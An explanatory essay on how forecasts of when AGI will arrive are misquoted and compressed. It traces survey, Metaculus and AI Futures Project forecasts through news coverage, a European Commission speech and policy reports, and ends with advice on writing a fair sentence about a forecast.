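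The drop was probably real. AI Impacts asks a new group of researchers each time, so the survey can't show that any individual changed their mind. The 2023 group also came from six conferences and journals instead of two, and a wider group might have held different views. But the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences appeared to have very similar opinions to the full sample.

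The forecast date depends partly on who answers. Respondents who had studied for their first degree in Asia expected HLMI, the "every task" milestone, 11 years earlier than the others. But even if the 2022 sample had contained none of these people and the 2023 sample had contained nobody else, that would account for only about 11 of the 13 years.

The survey's two ways of asking for a date don't explain the drop either. In 2023, the version of the question that produces later dates gave a forecast of 34 years until HLMI, still less than the 37 years that both versions combined gave in 2022.

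The bigger problem with "13 years in one year" is that it suggests a steady rate. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. That comparison is cleaner because AI Impacts designed the 2022 survey to repeat the 2016 one, with almost identical questions and the same two conferences. Other researchers ran a follow-up in 2019, but they changed the definition of HLMI, so their result isn't comparable. The date therefore barely changed for six years and then dropped within fourteen months. If it had kept falling by 13 years every year, it would have been 2034 in 2024 and 2021 in 2025.

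The same surveys also support several other claims about how far opinion moved.

| Forecast | 2022 to 2023 | 2016 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% date for every occupation (FAOL) | 48 years earlier | 20 years earlier |
| 50% date for every task (HLMI) | 13 years earlier | 14 years earlier |
| Dates for single tasks, such as folding laundry | 1 year earlier on average | Later for 15 of 18 tasks |

The choice of starting year matters most for the FAOL date. That date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, so more than half of the 48-year drop that followed only reversed the earlier change.

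Most coverage leaves out FAOL. This makes full automation look closer, but it also makes the change in researchers' views look smaller, at 13 years instead of 48. But the forecast wait fell by about 35% for both, from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for FAOL.

Forecasts for individual tasks moved much less. Respondents in 2023 gave earlier dates than the 2022 group for 21 of the 32 tasks in both surveys, and later dates for the other 11. The 10% date for HLMI moved by only two years, from 2029 to 2027. A writer who wanted to play down the change could accurately report that the average forecast for a task became one year earlier over a year that included ChatGPT's release. Some of the shift to later dates since 2016 may be automatic, since a task expected by 2021 has to get a later date if it hasn't happened by 2022.

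A fourth round followed in December 2024. The title of its report, ending "sooner than we thought", suggests that opinion kept moving in the same direction, though perhaps not on every question. The forecast date for solving a famous open problem in mathematics moved later, from 2050 in the 2023 round to about 2054, but this may reflect a difference in how the two figures were calculated. A writer in 2026 who cites the 13-year drop as the latest change in researchers' opinion has left out the December 2024 round.

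This mistake is easy to make because the journal version of the paper came out in October 2025 with the 13-year comparison in its abstract. PYMNTS, for example, presented the two-year-old survey as released "this month". A claimed change is measured between the dates when people answered, which can be long before the results are published.

### From 50 years away to five

80,000 Hours also makes a larger claim in a caption in its review of AGI forecasts. It writes that in four years the average estimate on the forecasting platform Metaculus "has plummeted from 50 years to five years". The estimate is for the stricter of Metaculus's two AGI questions, which opened in 2020.

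Both numbers count years from when the forecast was made. Fifty years from 2020 is about 2070, and five years from 2024 is about 2029, so the forecast date moved about 41 years earlier. The other four years of the 45-year drop would have happened even if no forecaster had changed their mind, because four years had passed.

The direction of the change depends on the period:

- From 2020 to 2024, the forecast moved about 41 years earlier.
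- From February 2025 to February 2026, it moved two years later, from 2031 to 2033.
- From October 2025 to October 2026, it moved almost three years earlier, from October 2033 to November 2030.

The change claimed in the caption runs from the year the question opened to a date before the forecast began to rise. 80,000 Hours reports the two-year rise in the body of the same article, but the caption is easier to copy, and the article's title, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, also describes a decline.

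Whether the omission matters depends on what the writer wants to show. The long comparison is the right one for the claim that Metaculus users expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2020, and a later rise of two years hardly affects that claim. The caption doesn't show which way forecasts are moving now, because the period it describes ended about two years ago. A reader who sees "plummeted" without dates will probably assume that forecasts are still falling.

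Some of the fall could also be due to a change in who was forecasting, since anyone can join Metaculus. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using the same definition gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048. In January 2025, Metaculus users gave it the same chance by 2027. These forecasts were made more than two years apart, before and after ChatGPT's release, so the gap may not be due only to who was answering. But a gap of 21 years is large enough that an influx of AI enthusiasts after 2022 could have moved the Metaculus average noticeably without anyone changing their mind.

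### The "delayed" forecast of January 2026

In January 2026 several news outlets reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, had moved his forecast later. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc's was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". A new computer model of AI progress from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, prompted the reports, and a website displayed the dates the model produced.

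The outlets were right that Kokotajlo expected AGI later than he had when the scenario came out in April 2025. But in a correction published the same month, the AI Futures Project accused them of "substantial errors", which it sorted by type.

| Error | Outlets |
|---|---|
| Implying that the authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027 | Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old most likely year with a new date of another kind | Guardian, Independent, Daily Mirror, Washington Post |
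| Presenting dates made with Eli Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view | Guardian, Independent, Daily Mirror, Washington Post |

#### A mode compared with a median

The 2027 in the scenario's title was a most likely year, while the new dates were medians or came from running the model with median inputs. The median usually falls later, so comparing the two makes the forecast seem to have moved later even when it hasn't changed. The invented forecast has a most likely year of 2029 and a median at the end of 2033, so a journalist who read the first number in one article and the second in a later one would report a delay of more than four years.

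#### A colleague's settings

When the model's website opened, its default dates used the median inputs of Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035, so mistaking Lifland's forecast for Kokotajlo's makes Kokotajlo's timeline look about four years longer.

The default dates came from Lifland's settings, but the outlets had treated them as another person's belief. They weren't exactly Lifland's view either. Lifland's median for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers, was about a year and a half later than the model's. For AGI, Lifland chose a date a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out some of the ways in which AI could speed up its own development.

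#### Confidence nobody had expressed

The authors wrote in the correction that they "certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year", and that this had also been true in April 2025. Their published numbers support this. According to 80,000 Hours, the forecast behind the scenario gave roughly a 25% chance that superhuman coders would arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues had also added a clarifying note to the scenario in November 2025, before the headlines appeared.

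Inc's headline has another error, which the correction doesn't list. In the plot Lifland describes in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. It kills almost everyone in 2030 in one ending, and people survive in the other. So 2027 wasn't the year AI ended humanity in the scenario, let alone the year an expert had predicted it would.

### Two and a half years, or seven

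The AI Futures Project published its correction with a history of both men's forecasts, going back as far as it could find them. These are their medians for AGI, which the group defines as AI better than top human experts at virtually every task.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
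| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Where someone had named only a year, the group used the middle of that year. On that basis, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years between the scenario's publication and the correction, from mid-2028 to December 2030. Lifland's moved about three and a half years.

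Very little of this change happened in January. Kokotajlo had already said "around 2030" in November, so his forecast moved by less than six months in the weeks before the headlines. The model and its website were new, but he had pushed his forecast back over most of 2025, and the delay they supposedly revealed was largely visible in public statements that attracted much less attention.

The version that spread was a seven-year delay. On 12 October 2026, Voss reported under the headline *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI "from 2027 to 2034" in January. Both dates are wrong. His median had been 2027 until early 2025, but it was already 2028 when the scenario came out and 2030 before the January update. Starting from 2027 adds about a year to the delay since publication. His median in January was December 2030, so ending at 2034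 adds another three or four years.

The year 2034 probably began as the website's default date for superintelligence. Further down in the article, Voss writes that Kokotajlo's estimate pushes "superintelligence to around 2034" and says nothing more about AGI's date. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task, comes after AGI in these forecasts, so the headline changed which event was forecast, as well as whose forecast it was and what kind of date it gave.

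Voss also quotes the phrase "somewhat slower" to describe the pace of real progress. The phrase comes from a message Kokotajlo wrote in November 2025, which the AI Futures Project reproduces in its correction. The next sentence of that message begins, "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". Anyone who traced the quotation to its source would have found the headline's starting date corrected there.

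By October the correction had been online for nine months, with a line at the top directing readers to a newer forecast. Someone who searched for Kokotajlo's timeline that month could still find the seven-year delay first, reported as news.

#### What the authors concede

The AI Futures Project calls the comparison of an old mode with a new median a mistake, but accepts some of the blame because it hadn't made the figures for a proper comparison easy to find. It says people other than these journalists also had trouble following how its views had changed. The group had explained in the top left corner of the website that the default dates used Lifland's settings, but it changed the default to Kokotajlo's anyway.

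The title had a more complicated history than the correction suggests. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in early 2024. That median had moved later by the time they published, but shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so they left it unchanged. The whole team still regarded 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the most likely one. Lifland said "we could debate" whether the scenario was meant to follow the median or the mode.

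So 2027 started as one author's median and became the team's most likely year while the text stayed the same. The team had published the later medians, but a reader who knew only the title couldn't tell which kind of date it contained. That makes comparing 2027 with a new median a fairly natural mistake, though it doesn't excuse attributing Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo, which the website's explanation would have prevented. The team wrote two endings partly because a single one might make them look more confident than they were, and they could have taken the same care with the year.

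### What happened to the forecast next

After that delay, the group's first quarterly update, in April 2026, moved its forecasts earlier. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their timelines "haven't changed much" but were slightly shorter, and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. They judged that AI was progressing 70–90% as fast as the scenario had predicted.

Their August chart can mislead anyone measuring the change since January, because it shows dates for the automated coder, not for AGI.

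| Forecaster | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 in the January table and is November 2027 in the August one, but the two dates are for different milestones. The January date is for an AI that outperforms top experts at everything, and the August date is for one that replaces programmers, which should arrive well before that. Most of the difference was therefore already there in January, and it would be misleading to cite the two posts as evidence that he had brought AGI forward by three years. The August post also says that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It presents this as a clarification of what the group had been forecasting, but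 the January post described its figures simply as forecasts of what will happen in the world.

The August post includes a simple calculation that shows how easily such dates move. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain over working without AI was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. Twice as fast is a gain of 1 and twenty times as fast is a gain of 19, so reaching an automated coder takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, after a correction for one unusually strong model, suggested that the gain was doubling every three and a half months. With that doubling time, the same calculation gives November 2027. Nobody knows the doubling time to within six weeks, so a half-year shift between two updates may reflect only a slightly different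 guess.

The next change was much larger. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially and deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. Lifland's forecast moved further. Its August median for the automated coder, which should be the easier milestone, was January 2030, so the date for a superhuman researcher must have moved earlier by more than two years in under three months.

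Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The authors calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August even the fastest of their forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They now put AI's contribution five months *ahead* of the scenario. (This isn't the same measurement as August's 70–90%, which covered the scenario's predictions more generally, so the two can't be subtracted to show how much progress sped up.)

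The group then estimated the arrival date in several ways. Extending recent figures on how much of its research Anthropic has automated gave late 2027, while extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to the runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. Most of the results fall in 2027, but they rely on much of the same evidence from one company. METR also wouldn't be surprised if the speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The group calls its attempt to find out why its model had been wrong highly preliminary. It published quickly because it thought the subject was urgent, and it acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors, though it thought they were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusion.

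Their own title, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, was worded less carefully. "Looks like" is a mild qualifier, but the title leaves out the condition about a slowdown and changes "likely" to "will". Ten months earlier, the same group had complained that newspapers made it sound confident about 2027. "After all" also suggests that the group had once predicted 2027, given it up and returned to it, which is close to the story they had corrected in January.

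### Why neither change is enough alone

Kokotajlo's record supports at least four accurate headlines about how his AGI forecast has changed:

- It moved about 40 years earlier between 2018 and January 2026.
- It moved two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026.
- It hardly moved between November 2025 and January 2026.
- It moved earlier between January and November 2026, probably by about three years.

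The last figure is an estimate. In November the authors gave chances ranging from 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is how they describe the same AGI milestone, would arrive before 2028. If Kokotajlo still expects it soonest and gave at least 50%, his median is now the end of 2027 or earlier, compared with December 2030 in January.

The first figure is rough too, because Kokotajlo didn't state a median in 2018. The group inferred 2070 from his Metaculus forecast of a 30% chance by 2040, on a question that might have a lower bar than AGI. Some later entries are for other events, such as the "point of no return" and the automation of 99% of remote jobs. The history is useful because it includes the source of each number, but a change of a year or two between old entries may only reflect a change of question.

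Quoting the January change alone suggests that a prominent forecaster was losing confidence in early AGI, and perhaps that the scenario had failed. Voss uses it this way. A journalist writing in January couldn't have known about April or November, but even with the right numbers, they needed to tell readers that Kokotajlo still gave even odds of AGI within five years, and that as recently as 2020 he had expected it decades later. By October the claim was also out of date, because the group had published two updates in the opposite direction.

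Quoting only the November change gives the opposite impression, that these forecasters have steadily moved their AGI dates earlier, or that they firmly predicted 2027 all along and events have proved them right. Readers wouldn't learn that the same people had moved their dates later throughout 2025, or that in August they had thought November's evidence very unlikely. The forecasters also call for an urgent pause in frontier development in the November post, so a sceptical reader might suspect them of choosing an alarming date. But the group published its later dates in 2025 even though they weakened its case for urgency, which counts against that suspicion.

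Two large moves in opposite directions within two years could mean that the authors overreact to the latest evidence. If they could have foreseen that they would move back, they shouldn't have moved so far. But METR's estimate surprised them, and a good forecaster wouldn't ignore a surprise that large. A few updates aren't enough to show which explanation is right. The date for a superhuman researcher will be tested fairly soon.

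Both moves are also small compared with the uncertainty the forecasters had stated. In August, Lifland gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave it a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027. All three already considered automation in 2027 a real possibility, and in November they judged it much more likely.

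## Trace a forecast through policy documents

Governments rarely run their own surveys of AI researchers. Officials usually take their AGI dates from company leaders, reviews or think-tank reports, and those dates may have come from someone else. To check a date in a policy document, a reader has to trace it back to the people who made the forecast. In 2025 a campaign group in Ireland tried to do this with two sentences from a speech about the European Union's budget.

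### A date in a budget speech

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that at the time of the last budget negotiations "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025) is mostly about money. The EU had committed 90% of its budget for 2021–2027, about €1.2 trillion, based on plans it made in 2019 and 2020. Von der Leyen wanted the next budget to leave more room for surprises, and she gave AI as one example, followed by storms, floods and heatwaves.

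Von der Leyen's argument depended only on the old forecast being wrong, since a budget fixed in 2020 would have been out of date whether AI was one year or ten years from approaching human reasoning. Perhaps for that reason, she didn't name a source for the new date, define "human reasoning" or give a probability. It also isn't clear whether "we" meant the Commission or people in general. "Approach" is a weak verb, because AI could approach human reasoning for years without matching it, and some people would have said in May 2025 that it was already approaching it.

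Three months earlier, she had attributed the same forecast to others. In the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, given in Paris on 11 February, she said, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." "Some expect" was accurate, since Amodei, for one, had been saying such things in public. The date hardly changed between the two speeches, but by saying "we expect" in the later one, she presented the forecast as the Commission's own.

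### What the Commission disclosed

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim. It waited about three months for an answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). The Commission said it had relied on its staff's professional knowledge and on scientific literature, and named four people. Three were executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal who has won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour.

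The answer may not show what von der Leyen's speechwriters had read. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reported that ICCL had found at least one link in the answer that came from ChatGPT, and had complained to the European Ombudsman. The Commission replied that its staff use AI in their daily work, always with human oversight. The link makes it reasonable to suspect, though it doesn't prove, that someone looked for sources after the speech. A list of sources that support a sentence is less informative than a list of the sources it came from.

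On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). More than 200 people had signed their open letter by 14 November. The Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces a long passage in which the signatories call the statement "unscientific and inaccurate". They write that von der Leyen relied on Amodei, Huang and Altman, whose remarks they dismiss as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology".

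The signatories left Bengio off that list. He doesn't run a company that sells AI or chips, and he has spent years warning about the technology's dangers. Someone who read only the letter would wrongly conclude that the Commission had listened only to people with something to sell, so the letter also quotes the disclosure selectively. The signatories' main complaint still holds, because three of the four people named were executives with a financial interest in high expectations.

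RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* includes the Commission's response. A spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI in the following year. "We are saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested," the spokesperson said, adding that planning therefore had to stay flexible.

This is a fair summary of why AI came up in the speech, but a less convincing account of what von der Leyen said, because "we expect this to happen already next year" is a prediction, even if a vague one. The Commission stood by her claim that the old date was wrong and stopped defending her prediction about next year, though it did not retract the statement.

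### How "approach" became "reach"

Most people who repeated the sentence made it stronger, whatever they thought of it. On LessWrong, a forum where many people expect AGI soon, someone quoted it accurately under the title *President of European Commission expects human-level AI*. One commenter thought "approaching" was reasonable and took the remark as a sign of a general shift towards earlier dates. A sceptical columnist on TechCentral.ie wrote that von der Leyen had said AI "will reach human-levels of reasoning in 2026". MLex's summary also used "reach". L'Indipendente changed the verb when it translated the quotation into Italian, so its readers saw the stronger claim inside quotation marks.

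Combs's *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* departed furthest from von der Leyen's words. It explains superintelligence as AI that would surpass human reasoning, although she hadn't used the word or said that AI would surpass anyone. Further down, the article quotes her sentence correctly. The confusion probably came from the open letter, which criticises the executives' claims about "superintelligence" and "AGI". A week later, two of the critics, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), repeated it in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*. They wrote that she had echoed executives' speculation about both, but neither term appears in the speech.

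The scientists' claim also became stronger when others reported it. CADE, a digital-policy project, reported in *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* that the signatories "stress that no empirical data currently support predictions" of imminent human-level reasoning. The passage on the Czech blog makes a narrower claim, that the three executives weren't relying on empirical evidence. There could still be evidence that the executives didn't cite, and by November 2025 there were several years of benchmark results to argue about.

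*Scientists Challenge von der Leyen's AI Timeline Claims in Open Letter*, a summary posted by saubeidl on a news-feed site, added a new claim, that in the scientists' view her timeline "contradicts scientific consensus that such parity is unlikely before 2050". The year 2050 appears only once in the three quotations below the summary, in von der Leyen's own sentence about what "we" used to think. The summary seems to present the earlier expectation she described as the scientists' current consensus.

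No such consensus existed. A writer could cite ESPAI's 2047 date for AI being able to do every task to claim that AI researchers contradicted the letter, or its 2116 date for AI being able to do every occupation to claim that they supported it.

The letter itself also doesn't establish what scientists think. People sign open letters because they agree with them, so 200 signatures don't show how many colleagues read the letter and disagreed. RTÉ called the signatories "AI scientists". According to CADE, they came from psychology, sociology, ethics and cognitive science as well as computer science, and they described themselves as experts in AI "and its societal impacts". Those fields are relevant to how a government should use a company's claims, but they give the signatories less authority to judge what next year's models will be able to do.

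### Did the forecast change, or only the forecasters?

Von der Leyen's two dates are 24 years apart. If the first came from surveys of researchers and the second from executives, part of that gap exists because the two groups disagree, as they already did in 2020.

The disclosure, as L'Indipendente describes it, doesn't link the 2050 date to any of the four people or to a particular study, so one can only compare it with forecasts from around the time of the budget negotiations. The dates in ESPAI's 2016 survey and Metaculus's 2020 forecast were all later than 2050. A model that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 gave a 47% chance by 2050 of AI with effects as large as the industrial revolution's. This is the closest match, and "around 2050" would be a fair summary of it, but nobody has shown that the Commission used it.

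All of these forecasts are for AI matching or surpassing people, which is much more demanding than approaching human reasoning. If the baseline did come from one of them, the new date not only has a different source but also refers to the less demanding event.

Comparisons that keep the same source and question on both sides look like this.

| Source | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Change |
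|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, every task | 2061 (in 2016) | 2047 (in 2023) | 14 years earlier |
| ESPAI, every occupation | 2138 (in 2016) | 2116 (in 2023) | About 20 years earlier |
| Metaculus, stricter AGI question | About 2070 (in 2020) | 2031 (in February 2025) | About 39 years earlier |
| Von der Leyen | Around 2050 | 2026 | 24 years earlier |

So forecasts had moved a long way since the EU planned its budget, and the speech could have shown this without a mixed comparison. The Metaculus figures would have made the point more forcefully, because they show a larger change and come from a source anyone could look up. They would also have put AGI six years away instead of one.

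Comparing executives' earlier and later forecasts would also have been fair, but that requires knowing what Amodei, Altman and Huang were saying in 2019 and 2020. If they already expected AI to advance much faster than most researchers did, their forecasts may have moved by much less than 24 years.

### Poor sourcing and a good forecast

Von der Leyen's prediction had mostly come true by late 2026, whether or not she had good grounds for it. AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and almost all of the FrontierMath problems, and it was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's model research and development. This seems to fit any sensible meaning of "approach human reasoning", and in mathematics AI had gone well past almost everyone.

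The stronger versions of the forecast were less accurate, since AI could not yet do most cognitive work as well as people. Even Lifland and colleagues, who expect fast progress, weren't sure in November 2026 that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. A journalist who now writes that von der Leyen correctly predicted human-level AI or superintelligence would be crediting her with claims that came from misquotations.

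The signatories were wrong to call her statement inaccurate, though this was less obvious when they wrote the letter. In November 2025, AI could win mathematics competitions and rank among the best competitive programmers, but it could also miss a fourth stripe added to an Adidas logo or fail to run a small vending-machine business. People who gave more weight to the failures had evidence for doubting that AI was close to human reasoning.

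They were right about the sourcing, and the outcome doesn't change that. Executives had financial reasons to predict fast progress, so the Commission would probably have heard much the same from them if progress had been about to stall. Todd's finding that company leaders were only a little too optimistic gives officials some reason to listen to them now, but it rests on 18 months of progress, most of which had not happened when von der Leyen spoke.

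She could easily have repeated her February wording, or said that the heads of some AI companies expected it by 2026. Her audience would then have known whose forecast it was and could have decided how far to trust it.

### The speech as evidence in another report

Later in 2025 her sentence appeared on the first page of *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a policy report addressed to the Commission. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote it for the research organisation RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They open with her speech as a sign that senior politicians now talk about human-level AI arriving soon. After a second example, they write that the assumption that AGI may come soon "is increasingly taking hold" across governments, industry and experts. They recommend that the Commission's president order an official "AGI Preparedness Report".

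Negele and colleagues don't use von der Leyen's speech to estimate a date, and it is good evidence of how politicians talk. But a reader might count the Commission, industry and experts as three groups that had reached the same view independently. As far as the disclosure shows, the Commission's view came largely from industry. The executives' forecasts therefore enter the report twice, once through von der Leyen and once in the chapter on timelines, which lists company leaders as a group and warns about their incentives. The introduction quotes her without the Commission's later statement, made in the last month of research for the report, that it wasn't predicting human-level AI for 2026.

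Their second example is the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan. Shrishak and Birhane quote the same passage of the plan, in which the next generation of advanced models is "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". Negele and colleagues paraphrase the first part as saying that these models "could amount to" such a leap, which is weaker than the "expected" that the critics quote. Even the original wording is hard to prove wrong, because a leap "towards" AGI can stop anywhere short of it and the passage gives no year. Anyone who cites the plan as an official forecast that AGI is near has to add the date themselves.

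### Forecasts that didn't reach the summary

The executive summary of the RAND Europe report puts the arrival of AGI plausibly "between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier". The authors define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. They describe the range as very uncertain and as one plausible scenario, not a precise forecast. But the underlying chapter contains several forecasts that a reader of the summary wouldn't expect.

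Its main source is Todd's review of expert forecasts for 80,000 Hours, which covers five groups. Negele and colleagues describe their forecasts as follows.

| Group | Forecast as the RAND Europe report gives it |
|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | Roughly two to five years away |
| AI researchers (ESPAI, 2023) | About 25% by the early 2030s, 50% by the 2040s |
| Metaculus users (late 2024) | About 25% by 2027, 50% by 2031 |
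| Samotsvety, a team of forecasters | About 25% by the late 2020s |
| Superforecasters (2022) | "Substantially later medians" |

The superforecasters, whose dates are the latest, are the only group without a number, although numbers were available. A summary of Todd's review under its other title, *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* (2025), gives their estimate as a 25% chance by 2047. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of the tournament that produced the forecasts, reports a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060 and a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

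Readers have good reasons to give these forecasts little weight. They closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and superforecasters have since repeatedly underestimated AI. Negele and colleagues mention that the forecasts predate some of the latest progress. Readers could have weighed that warning better if they had seen the predicted dates, since "substantially later" might mean 2040 or 2100.

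The other rows also have gaps. The researchers' dates are for ESPAI's question about every task, and the much later date for every occupation doesn't appear beside them. The Metaculus figures were about a year old. By October 2025, while the authors were still gathering sources, the median had moved from 2031 to October 2033. They stated that the figures were from late 2024, so a careful reader could have checked for newer ones.

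They also made Todd's conclusion slightly firmer. Todd wrote that AGI before 2030 "seems within the range of expert opinion, even if many disagree", and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable. Negele and colleagues write that the forecasts put it "clearly within the range of serious expert opinion", and keep the point that many experts expect it later. They pass on specific doubts about the company leaders and the researchers, but leave out Todd's more general warning that no group of experts can tell us when AGI will arrive.

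The latest dates come from a second source, a 2023 review by Wynroe for the research group Epoch AI. It combined forecasts of "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Wynroe's team kept forecasts from explicit models apart from those based on people's overall judgement.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 8% | 27% | 54% | About 2080–2090 |
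| Judgement | 25% | 57% | 88% | Mid-2040s |

If the chances rise steadily between 2030 and 2050, the probability by 2040 is about 17% in the models and about 41% in the judgement-based forecasts. In both cases AGI, or something like it, is more likely to come after the summary's range than during or before it. The summary extends that range only with "or even earlier", though adding "or much later" would have been just as accurate.

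Negele and colleagues note that the judgement-based results are broadly consistent with Todd's review. That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both reviews summarise largely the same forecasters, drawing on Metaculus, Samotsvety and the AI Impacts surveys.

None of this weakens the report's main recommendation. A government should prepare for something as disruptive as AGI even if the chance of it arriving by 2040 is 17%, and the report claims only that AGI is likely enough to deserve attention. The omission matters when someone quotes the range from the summary as the date when experts expect AGI. Events so far have also favoured the report. By November 2026, the more worrying possibility was that the range, which starts in 2030, starts too late.

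### A report that kept the range

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* handles the same uncertainty differently. World leaders asked for the series at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and Bengio chairs it. The second edition uses new research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the foreword, the aim was to help policymakers understand "the range of potential outcomes" through more specific scenarios and forecasts.

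At least one official text preserved the range. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2026) summarises the findings for an Australian audience. The possibilities it lists for the years to 2030 include AI slowing down, reaching a plateau or continuing to improve.

A list of scenarios that includes both a plateau and continued progress will probably look right whatever happens, and a minister can't tell from it how much to spend on preparing for each. The document also uses forecasts, which helps because they can include probabilities and people can check them later. An official who has to choose between two policies may still prefer a report with a date in it, which is probably one reason single dates spread so easily.

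The Commission had the first edition of this report in January 2025, four months before von der Leyen's budget speech. The EU had nominated one of the experts who contributed to it. Quoting the report would have supported her argument for a flexible budget better than citing a date, because a flexible budget is meant for a wide range of possible outcomes.

### What each step leaves out

A forecast usually starts in a table of results, then moves to an abstract, a news story, an advocacy brief or report, and finally an official text. Writers often skip steps. Negele and colleagues, for instance, cite the ESPAI paper directly as well as Todd's review. The 2023 ESPAI forecasts show what can be lost between steps.

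| Step | What a reader finds | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Full results | Dates for tasks and occupations, from two ways of asking, with the spread of answers | |
| Abstract | 50% by 2047 for every task and by 2116 for every occupation | The 17-year gap between the two ways of asking about tasks, and most of the disagreement |
| News headline (PYMNTS) | Human-level intelligence "could arrive by 2047" | The 2116 date and the 50% |
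| Chapter of a policy report (Negele and colleagues) | About 25% by the early 2030s and 50% by the 2040s | The 2116 date |
| Summary of the same report | Plausibly 2030–2040, "or even earlier" | All the probabilities, and who gave them |

The summary's range draws on other forecasts besides the survey. But an official who read only the last row could write, without misquoting anyone, that experts think AGI may arrive in the 2030s, and readers of that official's paper wouldn't learn that one of the expert surveys behind it also contains the year 2116.

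Most of these cuts are reasonable on their own. An abstract can't include every chart, a headline has room for one number, and an executive summary is supposed to leave out a chapter's details. They become a problem together because each writer shortens the previous writer's version, usually without checking what that writer had already removed. Writers tend to cut qualifications before dates, because a sentence still makes sense without the qualifications.

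Omitting the source's name does the most damage because it makes a forecast hard to check. A reader who sees "50% by 2047" next to the name of the survey can find the other date in the same abstract within a few minutes. Von der Leyen didn't name her sources, and ICCL needed a formal request and about three months to get the names of four. The origin of the 2050 date is still unknown.

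## Correct a misquotation and write a fair sentence

A fair sentence about a forecast tells the reader who answered and how many of them, what event they were forecasting, the probability, the date, when they answered, and the strongest result that points the other way. For the 2023 round of ESPAI, a writer could put it like this:

> In October 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (1,714 answers). Others were asked about every occupation instead of every task, and gave a 50% chance by 2116 (774 answers).

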